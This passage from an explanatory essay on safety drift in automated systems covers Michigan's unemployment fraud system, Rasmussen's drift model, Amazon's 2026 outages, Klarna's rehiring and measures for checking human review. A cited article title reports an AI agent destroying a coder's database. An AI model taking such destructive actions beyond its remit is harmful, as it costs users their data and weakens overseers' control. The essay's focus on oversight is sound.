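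By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a state court approved a settlement of a further $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr says it covered about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. A separate federal case against Geskey and Moffet-Massey failed. The appeal court's chief judge, Sutton (2023), wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases broke clearly established law.

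### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone choosing it. He pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

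Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Together these pressures move work towards the third. People try small changes every day and keep the ones that save money or effort. They usually know when they are close to the first two boundaries, because the accounts look bad or staff are exhausted, but they may not notice the third until they have crossed it.

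Rasmussen thought that systems with several layers of protection were especially prone to drift. If one layer weakens, another usually catches the mistake, so nothing bad happens and the change looks safe. Uber's case fits this well. It is easier to defend delaying the brakes by a second if an alert driver is ready to take over, and to defend having only one driver if the car can brake for itself. Michigan's case fits less well, because the agency took people out of many fraud decisions in a single step.

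The model is qualitative, so it can't be used to locate the third boundary or measure how fast work is moving towards it. After an accident, almost any history can look like drift. Financial pressure can also move work away from the boundary, as it did at the American nuclear plants that had to compete on price.

To detect drift, an organisation should compare its present arrangements with the ones it approved, not with last month's. If a six-minute review gets 5% shorter every month, it lasts about one minute and 45 seconds after two years, but no single monthly report looks alarming. A single dated list of every change to the threshold, review, fallback and monitoring also helps, because anyone planning to weaken one of these safeguards can check whether someone has already weakened another that they are relying on.

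Managers can test the safety margin more directly by planting cases with known errors among the real ones. Reviewing a hundred planted cases a month takes ten hours at six minutes each. If reviewers caught 90 of the hundred a year ago and catch 60 now, the margin has shrunk, even if no one has been harmed. Managers can also ask reviewers which steps they skip on a busy day, but reviewers will answer honestly only if nobody gets into trouble for it.

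### Amazon's outages

Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026. One kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or accessing their accounts for six hours. Journalists at the Financial Times and CNBC obtained internal documents about the problems, but Amazon disputes much of what they reported. The table draws on two accounts of the dispute, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) and *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

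| Question | What the documents reportedly said | What Amazon says |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI play a part? | A draft named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted this before the meeting it was for | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Must senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes? | Yes, if a junior or mid-level engineer makes the change | No, and Amazon has introduced no new approval rules |
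| What was the meeting for? | A "deep dive" into the outages | A regular weekly review of operations |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to on the first question, because AI can contribute to a change without writing code. In the incident Amazon acknowledges, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It is unclear from the reports whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. The two sides directly contradict each other on the second question. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

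Amazon had also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Roytburg describes the cuts alongside the outages but gives no evidence that the cuts caused them. It would help to know how many of the people who left had reviewed code or maintained documents like the outdated wiki.

Requiring a senior engineer's approval would achieve little unless senior engineers had time to review the changes. Suppose one of them reviews three changes a day from each of eight junior colleagues. At 15 minutes per change, the reviews take six hours. If AI tools double the number of changes, the reviews take 12 hours, so the senior engineer has to rush them or let them pile up. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's impression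 does not show how common this is, but Amazon could check its records of how long reviewers spend on each change to find out.

### Klarna hires people again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

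Klarna's new recruits were to work remotely with flexible hours, and the assistant continued to handle most enquiries, so the company did not return to its old arrangement. It may simply have cut too far and then corrected the mistake, which is easier in customer service than in, say, radiology, because new agents need only short training.

### Signs to watch

Review time per case is the easiest sign to measure, since most software records when a reviewer opens and closes a case. The average can hide rushed reviews. If reviewers spend 10 seconds on half the cases and 12 minutes on the other half, the average is still about six minutes. A better measure is the number of cases closed faster than anyone could read the file.

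The override rate is the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change. A low rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewers approve everything. Charette cites an automated system that rated American veterans' disabilities and awarded significantly more than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings. An organisation can tell these explanations apart by having someone independent check a random sample of decisions. If the sample shows that 10% of decisions are wrong and reviewers change only 2%, the reviewers are missing at least four out of five errors.

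A growing backlog of complaints or appeals can reveal errors that reviewers miss. In Michigan, the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the unemployment agency stopped making automatic decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog had started to grow before the automated system, MiDAS, launched, so MiDAS cannot explain all of it. The share of appeals that succeed is also useful, because a backlog can shrink when people give up.

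Someone must be able to pause the system at any hour without asking a budget-holder. The head of Michigan's collections unit had no power to stop the collections. The organisation can also switch the system off for an afternoon once a year and count how many cases staff can handle without it, to test whether enough people are left to take over the work.
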